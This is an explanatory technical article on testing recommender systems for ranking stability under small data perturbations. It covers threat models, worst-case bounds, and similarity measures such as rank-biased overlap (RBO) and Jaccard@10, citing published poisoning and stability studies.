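# Red-teaming a recommender system for stability: what rank-only access and full access can each show

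## How small changes reach other people's recommendations

A recommender system is software that selects a few items for each user of a shop, streaming service or social network from a catalogue too large to look through. The items may be films, books, apps or places, and every recorded contact between a user and an item, such as a purchase, play, rating or click, is an interaction. Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues, in *You Might Also Like*, describe the data as a matrix with one row per user and one column per item. Most cells are empty because each user interacts with only a small fraction of the catalogue. The system estimates how much each user would want the items they haven't interacted with.

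For a given user, a model turns those estimates into a score for each item, and sorting the items by score produces that user's ranked list. The user normally sees only the first K entries, called the top K. Large services work in stages. Google's course on recommendation systems describes a common architecture in which one model cuts the catalogue down to candidates (on YouTube, from billions of videos to hundreds or thousands), another scores the candidates and selects about ten to display, and a final step re-ranks them, for instance by dropping items the user has disliked.

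Most recommenders use collaborative filtering, which ranks items for one person based on patterns in everyone's behaviour. User-based versions find people with similar histories and recommend what they chose. Item-based versions, which Calandrino and colleagues described in 2011 as the dominant approach, score pairs of items by how likely the same customer is to buy both. Sequential models, also called next-item models, learn from everyone's histories too, but they also use the order of a user's past interactions to predict the next one. One user's behaviour can therefore affect another user's recommendations unless the system is purely content-based, meaning that it relates items by their descriptions alone.

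### One click, another person's list

Suppose five customers of a camping shop each bought a tent and one other item. Ana, Ben and Cleo bought a stove, and Dev and Eli bought a lamp. A sixth customer, Fay, has bought only a tent. The shop's recommender counts how many customers own both items in each pair. Tent and stove score three and tent and lamp score two, so Fay's list ranks the stove above the lamp, and with K = 1 she sees only the stove. If one record changes so that Cleo's second purchase is a lamp, the scores become two and three, and after the next update Fay sees the lamp, even though her own record hasn't changed. The change reaches her through the table of counts, which the shop builds from everyone's purchases and uses for everyone's list.

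In a learned model, the parameters take the place of that table. Matrix factorisation, a standard technique, gives every user and every item a short vector of numbers. It scores an item for a user by multiplying their two vectors entry by entry and adding up the products. Suppose Fay's vector is (1, 0.5), the stove's is (0.60, 0.22) and the lamp's is (0.50, 0.40). Fay's scores are then 0.71 for the stove and 0.70 for the lamp. Training on one more lamp click from Cleo, whose vector is (1, 1), moves the lamp's vector slightly towards hers, to (0.52, 0.42). Fay's score for the lamp rises to 0.73, which puts it above the stove, even though her own vector hasn't changed. Every user's score for the lamp depends on the lamp's vector, so Cleo's click can change all of those scores.

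Such a small nudge was enough because the two items had nearly equal scores. Sorting is discontinuous, as Liang, Soloff and colleagues (2025) point out in *Assumption-free stability for ranking problems*, so stable scores do not guarantee a stable ranking. If items are ranked by their share of n votes, leaving out one voter moves the whole vector of shares by at most √2/n. With a million voters that change is tiny, but two items that are close enough can still swap places. Near-ties are common in real data. Liang, Soloff and colleagues note that many of Netflix's top-rated films have almost identical average ratings.

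Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022), in *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, measured how much deleting one training interaction changes the recommendations of four sequential models. The data were music plays, location check-ins, Wikipedia edits and Reddit posts, with between 134,489 and 1,293,103 interactions per dataset. The researchers trained each model twice from the same random seed and starting parameters, once on the original data and once after deleting a single randomly chosen interaction. Without the deletion, the two models would have been identical. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical lists, the average for most pairs of models fell between 0.75 and 0.95, and for some below 0.6. Accuracy hardly changed, so an operator who watched only accuracy would have missed the effect. One model's mean reciprocal rank, which measures how near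 the top of the list the user's actual next item appears, went from 0.8250 to 0.8241.

Oh and colleagues trace the effect to how models are trained. A model processes its data in small batches and adjusts its parameters after each one. A missing interaction alters one adjustment, so the next batch starts from slightly different parameters, and the difference compounds through later batches and further passes over the data. Training also rewards the model only for ranking the true next item high, which leaves the order of the other items free to change.

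An experiment with one of the four models supports the first part of this account. On the check-in data, deleting a random user's first interaction lowered average similarity to 0.856, compared with 0.934 for an interaction chosen from anywhere in the data and 0.961 for a user's last. An earlier change disturbs more of the training because more of it is still to come. This holds for models that train on their data in time order, and Oh and colleagues caution that it may not hold for others.

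A single user's activity can sometimes be detected on commercial sites too. Calandrino and colleagues tracked public lists of related items over time and, starting from a few things they already knew about a person, inferred other items the person had added. On LibraryThing, a book-cataloguing site, they could make 58 inferences per user at 50% accuracy, or 6 per user at 90%. Each update to such lists combines hundreds or thousands of transactions, but one reader's additions were sometimes still detectable, mostly for obscure books. The lists were attached to items, not people, but personal recommendations often use the same item similarities.

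### Changes to the data and changes to the input

All the examples so far alter training data, which has no effect until the platform retrains the model or recomputes its tables. After that, the change can affect any user's recommendations. A change to the inputs of an already trained model takes effect the next time the system computes a list. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, makes this distinction for machine learning in general, between poisoning attacks during training and evasion attacks during deployment. *CheatAgent* (2025), a paper on attacking recommenders built on language models, applies it to recommender systems.

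A change to a user's history and a change to an item's photograph differ in which users they affect and when. A trained sequential model computes each user's list from that user's own history, so adding a click to Cleo's history changes Cleo's list at once but Fay's only after retraining. If the model also uses images as input, a new photograph of the lamp can shift the lamp's score for every user without retraining.

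Neither kind of change requires an attacker. *FINEST* (Oh, Ustun and colleagues, 2024), a later paper on making recommenders more stable, gives the examples of a shopper who clicks on the wrong product and a bot that produces many interactions in a short time.

### Worst-case stability and what an attack can prove

"Stability" here refers to the recommendation lists themselves. Lavoura, Jungnickel and Vinagre (2025), in *Measuring the stability and plasticity of recommender systems*, use the word for a model's ability to retain past patterns after retraining on newer data, which they calculate from the change in accuracy on the older data. By their measure, a retrained model is stable if that accuracy holds steady, even if everyone's list has been reshuffled.

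Let B be the perturbation set, meaning every change that the test allows, for example "delete any one interaction". For a change b in B, let S(b) be the similarity between the lists before and after b, averaged over users, where 1 means identical lists and 0 means lists with nothing in common. Several similarity measures would do, and the reasoning below works with any of them as long as the tester keeps to one. Worst-case stability is the lowest value that any allowed change produces:

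$$S^* = \min_{b \in B} S(b)$$

Now suppose a tester tries some of the changes in B and measures S(b) for each. Every one of those values belongs to the collection whose minimum is $S^*$, so none of them can lie below $S^*$. If T is the set of changes tried, then

$$\min_{b \in T} S(b) \;\ge\; S^*$$

The lowest similarity the tester has found is thus an upper bound on worst-case stability. It establishes that stability can fall at least this far. It leaves open how much further stability can fall, because the untried changes may have any values at all. Suppose B holds five changes and the tester has time for two:

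| Change | S(b) | Tried? |
|---|---|---|
| b₁ | 0.97 | yes |
| b₂ | 0.88 | yes |
| b₃ | 0.93 | no |
| b₄ | 0.62 | no |
| b₅ | 0.95 | no |

The tester can truthfully report that $S^*$ is at most 0.88, but can't infer from the two measurements that the real value is 0.62. Trying b₃ as well would not have lowered the bound. Trying b₄ would have lowered it to 0.62, but the tester would have needed to check b₅ too to know that this was the exact value.

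A failed attack proves even less. In the camping shop, let B consist of the five ways to switch one customer's second purchase between stove and lamp. A tester tries Dev's switch and then Eli's, and Fay's top item stays the same both times, giving a similarity of 1. Each of the three untried switches would replace that item, giving a similarity of 0. The tester has recorded a worst-case similarity of 1, the highest possible, when the true value is 0, the lowest possible.

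Research on image classifiers and language models has the same asymmetry. *New CleverHans Feature* (2018), a note on a software library for testing classifiers, explains that attacks give a lower bound on the true error rate, so they can show that a defence is broken but not that it works. The bound may be very loose, and in the extreme case attacks suggest an error rate near 0% when the true worst case is 100%. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) likewise treats robustness measured by attack as an upper bound on true robustness, since the search may have missed inputs that would succeed.

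Trying every change in B guarantees that the inequality is an equality. This is rarely practical for a recommender, since each change to the training data requires retraining. Oh and colleagues rule out brute force in their 2022 study for this reason. They trained on the first 90% of each user's interactions, so on their music dataset, testing the deletion of each interaction would take more than a million retrainings. Testing every replacement of an interaction's item with one of the other 999 would take more than a billion. The alternative is a mathematical proof that covers the untried changes, which is possible only for some models and some perturbation sets.

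The bound also depends on two conditions that are easy to get wrong. The changes tried must lie inside B, because a result obtained with ten deletions does not bound the effect of one deletion. S(b) must also be the true average over users. A tester who observes only a sample of users has an estimate of S(b), so the bound is subject to sampling error.

### Red-teaming and the two testers

Red-teaming began in the military and spread to cybersecurity before it reached AI. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that it has narrowed along the way from an exercise in critical thinking to a hunt for flaws in individual models. They want it to cover whole systems and the people around them. Red-teaming a recommender for stability is closer to the narrow kind. It means searching an agreed set of perturbations for the change that disturbs the recommendation lists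 most. The search has to be deliberate because random trials rarely hit the worst case. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) give the example of a system that fails one time in a billion. A million random tests have just under a 0.1% chance of exposing that failure.

Testers can run the search with black-box or white-box access. An outside tester has black-box access, as a customer or rival does. They can act on the platform and see the ranked lists it returns or, in the narrowest case, only one item's position. An inside tester, who works for the platform or with its consent, has white-box access. They have the parameters, training code and training data, and can retrain the model at will. *A Deep Dive into Fairness, Bias, Threats, and Privacy in Recommender Systems* (2024) calls white-box attacks unrealistic in practice because a platform's security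 keeps such knowledge from its adversaries. This objection applies to criminals but not to a platform testing itself, which already has that knowledge.

Two testers who use the same perturbation set and the same similarity measure are trying to find the same number, $S^*$, which depends on the recommender and B but not on the tester's access. Access affects how well a tester can search, and so how close the lowest measured value is likely to come to $S^*$. An insider can do everything an outsider can and more, which is why Carlini and colleagues hold that robustness against white-box attackers implies robustness against black-box ones, and that the reverse does not follow.

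## Writing down the threat model

A threat model is a written statement of what an attacker wants, can change, can see and already knows. In a stability test it defines the perturbation set B and the conditions under which the tester searches B. NIST's taxonomy separates an attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and *Prompt-Unknown Promotion Attacks against LLM-based Sequential Recommender Systems* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes its attacker under the same headings. Recommenders need a finer division, because two testers who both claim "black-box access" may differ in whether they can see past the tenth item of a list or have a copy of last year's purchase data.

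A form with six entries covers most of these differences: the goal, the permitted changes and their budget, whether changes act at training or inference time, what the tester observes, what they know beforehand, and how many queries and retrainings they get. Testers should fill it in before they start, because someone who sets the budget after seeing the results can usually find one at which the recommender looks stable.

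### The six entries

The search objective depends on the attack's goal. A stability test concerns all users' lists, so the search minimises the average similarity S(b). Most published attacks instead promote one item, and their measure of success is the hit rate, the share of users whose top K contains that item.

An attack can greatly increase an item's hit rate while barely reducing measured stability. In *AlignPoison*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2026) attacked recommenders that generate an item's identifier piece by piece, much as a language model generates text. In a warm-up experiment, they added fake histories, making up 1% of the training data, in which a popular "trigger" item came just before the item they wanted to promote. On a dataset of industrial products, the promoted item's top-10 hit rate rose by 43.3 percentage points for histories ending in the trigger. But the promoted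 item displaces only one item from each top-10 list it enters, so the old and new lists share nine of eleven distinct items, a similarity of 0.82. If nothing else changed, the average similarity for histories ending in the trigger would be about 0.92, and including everyone else's lists would bring it closer to 1. The stability measured under a promotion attack may therefore be a very loose upper bound on worst-case stability.

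The permitted changes and the budget define B, and its size depends heavily on the unit of change. The music dataset in Oh and colleagues' 2022 study allows about a million single deletions, but there are about 2.6 × 10²³ ways to add one fake user with ten of its 1,000 items. Xie, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Sharpness-Aware Poisoning* that the number of possible attacks grows exponentially with both the number of fake users and the number of items each may interact with, and they limit both.

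Percentages can make a budget look smaller than it is. In *FINEST*, Oh and colleagues give 0.1% of interactions as an example of a minor perturbation. On the music dataset that would be more than a thousand interactions. Raising the budget adds changes to B and removes none, so worst-case stability can fall or stay the same but can't rise:

$$B \subseteq B' \;\Rightarrow\; S^*(B') \le S^*(B)$$

This ordering does not hold across different kinds of change. For example, we can't draw definite conclusions about the worst case for one added user from the worst case for one deleted interaction.

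What B contains also depends on whether changes act at training or inference time, even if both kinds add a few clicks. In *A Cognitive Distribution and Behavior-Consistent Framework for Black-Box Attacks on Recommender Systems*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) append items to a user's history and pass the longer history to an already trained recommender. Each trial takes one query instead of one retraining, so a tester can try far more changes. But an attacker needs access to a real customer's account to extend that customer's history, so the form should state which histories the attacker can extend.

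What the tester observes does not change B, but it limits what they can measure. With a top-10 list, an item that falls from ninth place to eleventh looks the same as one that falls to nine-hundredth. *AlignPoison* treats the rank of any item outside the returned list as infinite. Measurement also depends on whose lists the tester sees. The *AlignPoison* attacker can submit any invented history and get a list back. In *An Efficient and Effective Agentic Group Shilling Attack on Recommender Systems* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026), the attacker learns only from the lists shown to its own fake accounts, which may be a poor sample of what genuine customers see.

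Knowing the architecture, data or parameters also leaves B unchanged, but it helps the tester pick better candidates from B. Xie and colleagues used an existing attack, tuned to one type of model, to add fake users to a film-ratings dataset. The hit rate of the promoted items rose by 32% when the platform ran that type of model, but only by 16% to 22% when it ran one of three others. An attacker who knew the platform's architecture could have tuned the fake users to it.

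The last entry, queries and retrainings, limits how many changes the tester can try. If the changes act at training time, the tester can see a change's effect only by querying after the platform has retrained, and Xie and colleagues point out that attackers can't control when or how that happens. The *AlignPoison* attacker queries the unmodified recommender to decide what to inject, so those queries don't measure S(b) for any change. The attacker in Nguyen and colleagues' study adjusts its fake activity after each round, but the activity accumulates. By the fifth round, the lists reflect everything the attacker has added since the first, so it has measured one growing change at five sizes.

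### Three testers

These entries give the access labels exact meanings. With rank-only access, the tester sees ranked lists, usually cut off at K, but no scores, parameters or training data. With single-item rank access, the tester sees only the position of one item. White-box access is what the inside tester has, including the model's gradients. Gray-box access is anything in between, so the label is of little use unless the tester specifies what it includes, for example "the training data but not the parameters".

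Suppose the camping shop has grown into a marketplace with 100,000 customers and retrains its recommender every week. A rival, a seller and the shop's own team might fill in the form like this:

| Entry | Rival with a query interface | Seller watching one product's rank | Platform's own team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | Disturb as many lists as possible | Move own product up | Find the lowest S(b) |
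| Permitted changes and budget | Up to 100 fake customers, 20 purchases each | A new photo and title for own product | Delete, insert or replace any one interaction; also everything the rival or the seller could do |
| Time | Training | Inference | Both |
| Observed | Top 10 for any history submitted | Position of own product in one list | Every customer's full list |
| Known | Public catalogue | Public catalogue | Architecture, data and parameters |
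| Queries and retraining | 1,000 queries a day; waits for the weekly retraining | One look a day; no control over retraining | Unlimited queries; retrains copies as often as computing time allows |
| Access | Rank-only | Single-item rank | White-box |

The rival's 100 accounts are 0.1% of the customer base. *IndirectAD* (2025), a paper on promoting items with fake users, allows its attacker at most that share. In three months the rival sees the results of about thirteen retrainings, and each retraining also includes a week of genuine purchases. The platform's team can train two copies of the recommender on data that differ only in the change being tested.

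### Knowledge and capability

The platform's team knows more than the rival and can do more. Knowledge improves the search for changes to the data, and capability determines which changes that search can consider. A rival who stole the shop's entire database would know every purchase, but could still only add activity through accounts they control or remove what those accounts had added earlier. The team can delete anyone's purchase in a copy of the data and retrain on the rest.

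The original six-customer shop shows how far apart this can push two results. There the stove leads the lamp by three to two, so Fay sees the stove, and we assume that a tie leaves the stove on top. The rival may add one fake customer with any purchases. This can at best bring the lamp level with the stove, so Fay still sees the stove. The team may replace one item in one existing record and, as before, switching Cleo's stove for a lamp is enough to show Fay the lamp. Even if both testers know every record and try every change they are allowed, the rival will correctly report a worst-case similarity of 1 for Fay's top item and the team will correctly report 0, because they minimise over different sets of changes. With a budget of two fake customers, the rival would also reach 0.

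Carlini and colleagues' rule that white-box robustness implies black-box robustness holds only if the white-box tester's perturbation set includes everything the outsider can do. If a platform tests every single deletion and finds that none does much harm, it still has no guarantee against fake accounts.

Jia, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *PORE*, a method for building recommenders with provable guarantees, combine full knowledge with limited capability. Their attacker has every genuine user's ratings, the algorithm and its parameters, but can only add fake users, at most e of them. For a rating matrix M with genuine users U, fake users V, items I and possible rating values R, the set of matrices the attacker can produce is

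$$\mathcal{L}(M,e)=\{M' \mid M'_{ui}=M_{ui},\; M'_{vi}\in R,\;\; \forall u\in U,\, v\in V,\, i\in I\},\quad |V|\le e$$

The condition on u leaves every genuine rating unchanged, and the condition on v lets fake users rate any number of items in any way. Every change in the 2022 study by Oh and colleagues alters a genuine user's record, so the two perturbation sets do not overlap. A low similarity found in one and a guarantee proved for the other can therefore both be correct for the same recommender.

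### What the labels leave out

The published threat models fit into the same form, though they can look quite different there from what their labels suggest.

| Work | Its own label | Interaction data | Access to the model | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oh and colleagues, 2022 | Gray-box | All | Maximum history length | One interaction deleted, inserted or replaced |
| Xie and colleagues | Gray-box | All | None | Fake users, limited in number and profile size |
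| Jia and colleagues | White-box | All | Algorithm and parameters | Up to e fake users |
| Oh and colleagues, 2024 | None (a defence) | All | Full, including parameters | A small share of interactions |
| Zhang, Duan and colleagues | Black-box | None | Top-K lists for any history | A small share of fake histories |
| Zhang, Li and colleagues | Black-box | Historical logs | Top-k lists, limited queries | Items added to a user's history |
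| Zhao and colleagues | Black-box | Part | Lists, limited queries | A few fake accounts, new text for the item |

The 2022 study's gray-box label describes how its search method, CASPER, chooses an interaction. CASPER looks for the interaction that the most later interactions depend on. This requires the training data and the maximum number of past actions the model uses, but no parameters or gradients. Measuring the damage also requires retraining the model. An outsider with a leaked dataset could pick the interaction but could not delete it from the platform's records or retrain the platform's model. The study's similarity figures are therefore ones a platform could obtain for its own model.

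*FINEST* gives the model's designer full access. The designer is trying to make the lists more stable but doesn't know which training interactions someone has perturbed. A threat model for a defence has to include this limit, because a designer who knew the altered interactions could restore them.

The black-box label is the least reliable of the three. Zhang, Li and colleagues define an attacker who lacks the training data and sees only truncated lists, but their attack chooses items by how often they occur together in historical logs. Even if the logs are public, using them is data access, and a tester who repeats the attack without them is running a different test. Zhao and colleagues disclose that their attacker sees part of the interaction data, which they justify by noting that some Amazon customers publish reviews of what they buy. Their list of the attacker's capabilities includes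 fake accounts and limited queries but omits rewriting the promoted item's text, which the attack also does. *IndirectAD*, also labelled black-box, assumes public or partial data from the same platform or a closely related one.

The problem is older than these papers. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Retrieval-Augmented Review Generation for Poisoning Recommender Systems*, compared fourteen attacks by the knowledge they require. Ten need the complete user-item matrix, and eight of those need neither the model's architecture nor its parameters. All eight could be called black-box if the term covers only knowledge of the model. One of them is AUSH, which trains a neural network to generate fake profiles. Nguyen and colleagues list it among black-box attacks, although they also report that it must be fitted to the clean interaction matrix for every new target. Nguyen and colleagues' own threat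 model doesn't specify whether the attacker has the training interactions. Their pseudocode takes these interactions as an input, perhaps only because the experimenters need them to simulate the platform.

*AlignPoison* is the only attack in the table that comes close to rank-only access as defined here. Its attacker has the item catalogue but no real user histories and no popularity statistics beyond those the site publishes, such as a bestseller list. However, the attacker also has an interface that accepts arbitrary histories, which many customers of a real shop would not have.

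### How strong an attacker to assume

Jia and colleagues assume a strong attacker because they want to end what they call a cat-and-mouse game, in which researchers design a defence against known attacks and new attacks then adapt to break it. Detectors of fake users, for example, rely on statistical differences between fake and genuine ratings, and an attacker who knows this can choose ratings that remove the differences. A test against today's typical attacker can become outdated in the same way. According to Nguyen and colleagues, some earlier attacks needed hours of training before they could produce a fake profile, whereas their own uses a group of language-model agents and needs no training.

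A platform can't count on secrecy either. Xie and colleagues note that attackers can collect user behaviour through open interfaces or scrape it from public profiles. Zhao and colleagues infer the approximate hidden instructions given to a recommender built on a language model. An attacker who starts with rank-only access may therefore learn more about the system than its rankings.

The opposing criticism is that research often overestimates what attackers can do. *Towards more Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* (2023), a survey of practitioners, found that poisoning research assumes attackers can alter impractically large shares of the training data, and that research on black-box evasion and model stealing assumes impractical numbers of queries. Even small percentages can be unrealistic. On a platform with 100 million user histories, a 1% budget means the attacker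 has to create about a million fake ones without setting off a detector.

Defences also compete for money and staff. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) examines whether published attacks would satisfy a real attacker's goals, and which response would reduce the risk most cheaply. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), which concerns systems that detect network intrusions, cites an earlier finding that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker ever having used gradients to evade such a system. That argument applies only partly to recommenders, because a recommender shows its output to every customer, while intrusion detectors are not built for outsiders to query. Yang and colleagues also cite reports from Amazon, Sony and eBay that real attackers have used fake profiles against them.

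For a stability test, it is better to give the team ample knowledge of the system but strictly limit the changes it can make, as Jia and colleagues limit the number of fake users. Extra knowledge only helps the team search among the permitted changes, while permitting more changes alters the answer. A team that allows itself a million fake accounts may drive similarity close to zero but learn very little about what a rival could do with the hundred accounts it could maintain.

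The objection about priorities is still reasonable, because a white-box search can find a damaging change without showing how long an outsider would take to find it or what it would cost them. To learn this, a platform also has to run the rank-only test, with realistic limits on queries and retraining. For accidental changes, such as a mistaken click, the platform should instead check its own records to see how often they occur.

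## Measuring how far the lists moved

The threat model defines which changes a tester may try. To measure S(b) for one of them, the tester also needs a way to produce the two sets of lists and a rule for comparing them. Oh and colleagues proposed both in 2022 with Rank List Sensitivity (RLS), the average similarity of lists before and after a perturbation. Despite the name, a high value means a stable model, and *FINEST* expands the abbreviation as "Rank List Stability". Stability measures for rankings and top-K lists already existed, for example in *Classification, Ranking, and Top-K Stability of Recommendation Algorithms*, but RLS is the one that later work on sequential models has adopted.

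For a change to the training data, the procedure has five steps:

1. Train the recommender on the original data, and record the random seed and the starting parameters.
2. Make the change b in a copy of the data.
3. Train a second model on the copy, from the same seed and starting parameters.
4. Give both models the same test cases and save the full ranked lists. In each test case, the model receives a user's history up to some point and ranks the catalogue by how likely each item is to come next.
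5. Compute the similarity of the two lists for every test case, and take the average.

With N test cases, and with Aₙ and Bₙ as the two models' lists for case n, this gives

$$RLS = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \text{similarity}(A_n, B_n)$$

If the change is to a trained model's inputs, the tester skips the second training run and compares the model's lists with and without the change.

RLS is an average over test cases, while S(b) is defined as an average over users. By default, the study's public code holds out the last tenth of each user's interactions for testing, so a user with 500 interactions has 50 test cases and a user with 20 has two. Suppose one heavy user has 50 cases with a similarity of 0.95, and five light users have two cases each with a similarity of 0.60. RLS is then 0.89, but the average user's similarity is only 0.66. A tester who wants each user to count equally should average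 within each user first, then across users.

### Rank-biased overlap and Jaccard@10

Step 5 needs a similarity measure, and Oh and colleagues use two. Rank-biased overlap (RBO) compares the lists at every depth. At depth d it takes the share of items that the two top-d lists have in common, and it gives less weight to greater depths:

$$RBO = \sum_{d=1}^{|I|} w_d\,c_d, \qquad w_d = (1-p)\,p^{\,d-1}$$

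Here $c_d$ is the share in common at depth d, $w_d$ is the weight of that depth, |I| is the size of the catalogue, and p is a number between 0 and 1 that controls how quickly the weights shrink. Oh and colleagues recommend setting p to 0.9.

Suppose the camping marketplace used to show Fay a stove, a lamp, a mat and a rope, in that order. After a change to the data, she sees the lamp, the stove, the rope and the mat, and everything below fourth place stays the same.

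| Depth | Weight | Share in common | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.100 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.090 | 1 | 0.090 |
| 3 | 0.081 | 2/3 | 0.054 |
| 4 and below | 0.729 | 1 | 0.729 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.873 |

The swap of first and second place lowered the score by 0.100, and the swap of third and fourth lowered it by 0.027. Swapping tenth and eleventh would have lowered it by only 0.004.

Jaccard@10 ignores order within the top ten. It divides the number of items the two top-10 lists share by the number of distinct items across both, so two lists with m items in common score m/(20 − m). Fay's lists score 1 because her top ten contains the same items as before. Replacing one item gives 9/11, or 0.82. Replacing five, half the list, gives 5/15, or 0.33, which is lower than many readers would expect.

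The two measures can rank different changes as the most damaging. Let b₁ swap the first and tenth items in everyone's list, and let b₂ swap the tenth and eleventh.

| Change | RBO (p = 0.9) | Jaccard@10 |
|---|---|---|
| b₁: first and tenth swap | 0.77 | 1 |
| b₂: tenth and eleventh swap | 0.996 | 0.82 |

A search for the lowest RBO would pick b₁, and a search for the lowest Jaccard@10 would pick b₂. Chen and Jagadish (2026), in *The General Stability of Ranking*, describe the same problem for rankings built from weighted scores, such as university league tables. They measure how well a published ranking holds up under other reasonable weights by giving each alternative ranking a credit that shrinks with its distance from the published one. In one of their examples, two rankings each stay unchanged under 20% of the possible weights, but one has a general stability of 0.42 and the other only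 0.21, because most of the alternatives are much closer to the first. They vary the weights and not the data, but a red team also has to choose how to measure distance, and should do so before the search starts.

### Why accuracy misses the damage

The usual accuracy measures depend on only one item per test case, the one the user chose next. Mean reciprocal rank (MRR) averages 1 divided by that item's position, and Recall@10 is the share of cases in which the item makes the top ten. If the item stays in second place, its reciprocal rank stays at 1/2 even if the model has reshuffled everything else. Losses and gains can also cancel in the average, as when one user's next item drops from second to fourth while another's climbs from fourth to second.

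This is why MRR and Recall@10 barely moved in the 2022 experiments with random deletions, while average similarity, measured by RBO, mostly fell to between 0.75 and 0.95. *FINEST* connects such results to research on predictive multiplicity, the finding that one dataset can support many models with nearly the same accuracy but different individual predictions. Retraining after a small change can replace one of these models with another, with little effect on accuracy.

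Studies of retraining have the same limitation when they measure stability by accuracy, as Lavoura and colleagues did. They used Goodreads book reviews and relabelled half of the second year's items as new to force the models to adapt. Three algorithms had stability scores of 0.989, 1.008 and 1.038, where 1 means that retraining left the hit rate on the older data unchanged and a higher score means that it improved the hit rate. But the hit rate only measures whether one held-out item per user appears in the top twenty, so the other nineteen places could have changed completely.

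Heavier damage to the training data can lower accuracy. Betello, Siciliano and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Robustness of Sequential Recommender Systems Against Training Data Perturbations*, removed up to ten interactions from every user's training history. Removing the latest ones reduced accuracy by up to 60%, as measured by NDCG, which gives more credit the closer the right item is to the top of the list. Removing the earliest or middle ones had no significant effect. An operator can therefore use accuracy to detect large losses of recent data, but steady accuracy is not evidence that the lists have stayed the same.

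### A discrepancy in the published RBO values

The 2022 paper tells readers that two randomly shuffled lists have an RBO of about 0.5. Its printed formula gives a very different number. In two shuffled lists of n items, the top d of one list contains any given item with probability d/n, so the expected share in common at depth d is also d/n. Putting this into the formula gives

$$E[RBO] \approx \frac{1}{n(1-p)} = \frac{10}{n} \quad \text{for } p = 0.9$$

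For a catalogue of 5,597 items, the size of one of the study's datasets, the result is about 0.002. No other value of p makes the claim correct, because for a large catalogue the printed formula gives shuffled lists at most about 0.30. A score of 0.5 does fit a similar formula, in which p is near 1 and the weights are rescaled to add up to 1. Every depth then counts almost equally, so the score is roughly the unweighted average, across depths, of the share of items in common. For shuffled lists, that average is close to one half.

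Software can produce this version by default. Socket, a site that indexes open-source packages, shows a Python package for RBO that scores the lists 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 at 0.833 when the user doesn't set p. The shares in common at depths 1, 2 and 3 are 1, 1/2 and 1, and 0.833 is their plain average. The printed formula with p = 0.9 would give 0.226. There is no evidence that the 2022 study used this package, but a reported RBO can depend in this way on a setting that the paper never mentions. Defaults also differ between libraries. In PyTerrier's *Rank Biased Overlap (RBO)*, p is 0.99.

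The paper and the README by Oh and colleagues leave two readings open, but the public code could show which is correct. The README lists nine command-line options, including the batch size and the learning rate, but none for p. It names `src/lstm.py` as the file that handles evaluation, so anyone who wants to compare new results with the published ones should look there for the value of p.

If p was 0.9, unrelated lists score close to 0 and the first ten or twenty places dominate the result, so an average of 0.75 means substantial changes near the top, where users would notice them. If every depth counted equally, unrelated lists would score 0.5, so 0.75 is halfway between unrelated and identical, and the values below 0.6 are close to a random reshuffle. This equal-weight score describes the order of the whole catalogue. With 5,597 items, the first ten depths would carry less than 0.2% of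 the weight. If every user's top ten traded places with the next ten, the equal-weight score would still be 0.998, while RBO with p = 0.9 would be at most 0.25.

The study's 2022 comparisons hold under either reading if the same code produced all of them. Deleting a user's first interaction still disturbed the lists more than deleting the last. A reader can't tell from the RBO values how much of the visible list changed. Jaccard@10, which has no p, is the safer measure for that. A tester who reports RBO should always give p and the RBO score of two shuffled lists.

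### The noise floor

Because both training runs in the 2022 study start from the same seed, any difference between the lists must come from the deletion. But training can amplify a very small disturbance, so perhaps any change of that size would have reshuffled the lists just as much. Fixing the seed therefore does not show whether the deleted interaction itself mattered.

To separate them, the tester needs the noise floor, which is how much the lists differ when the model is retrained on the same data with another seed. Betello and colleagues measured it for SASRec, a sequential model that uses attention, and GRU4Rec, a sequential model that uses a recurrent network. They trained each model twice on each of four datasets, changing only the seed, and compared the top twenty items. FRBO in the table is a version of RBO for short lists, and it gives identical lists a score of 1.

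| Dataset | SASRec, Jaccard@20 | SASRec, FRBO@20 | GRU4Rec, Jaccard@20 | GRU4Rec, FRBO@20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens 100K (films) | 0.489 | 0.466 | 0.413 | 0.337 |
| MovieLens 1M (films) | 0.569 | 0.549 | 0.347 | 0.311 |
| Foursquare New York (check-ins) | 0.273 | 0.398 | 0.083 | 0.110 |
| Foursquare Tokyo (check-ins) | 0.267 | 0.418 | 0.165 | 0.210 |

A Jaccard@20 of 0.083 corresponds to about three shared items out of twenty, even though the data hadn't changed. Accuracy again changed little. Of the 32 comparisons, 23 differed by less than 1%, and the largest difference was 4.7%. The check-in datasets have far more items and only six to nine interactions per item, which may explain why their lists change so much between seeds. Each figure comes from a single pair of seeds, so we don't know how much the noise floor varies.

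These similarities are far below the 0.75 to 0.95 that Oh and colleagues report for one deletion with a fixed seed. However, the two studies used different models, data and list lengths, and the question about p makes their RBO values hard to compare. Showing whether a new seed moves the lists more than a deleted interaction does would require measuring both on the same system.

A tester can separate the effect of a deletion from the effect of reseeding by training several models on the original data D and several on the changed data D′, each with its own seed. Let N be the average similarity between pairs of models trained on D, and let C be the average similarity between a model trained on D and one trained on D′ with a different seed. Suppose two deletions both give a fixed-seed similarity of 0.80, and N is 0.78. If C is also 0.78 for the first deletion, removing that interaction changed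 the lists no more than reseeding would have. If C is 0.60 for the second, the interaction itself shaped people's recommendations. The tester should use the same split between training and test data throughout. Wegmeth, Vente and colleagues (2023) point out that this split often depends on a random seed too, and a new split would change the test cases.

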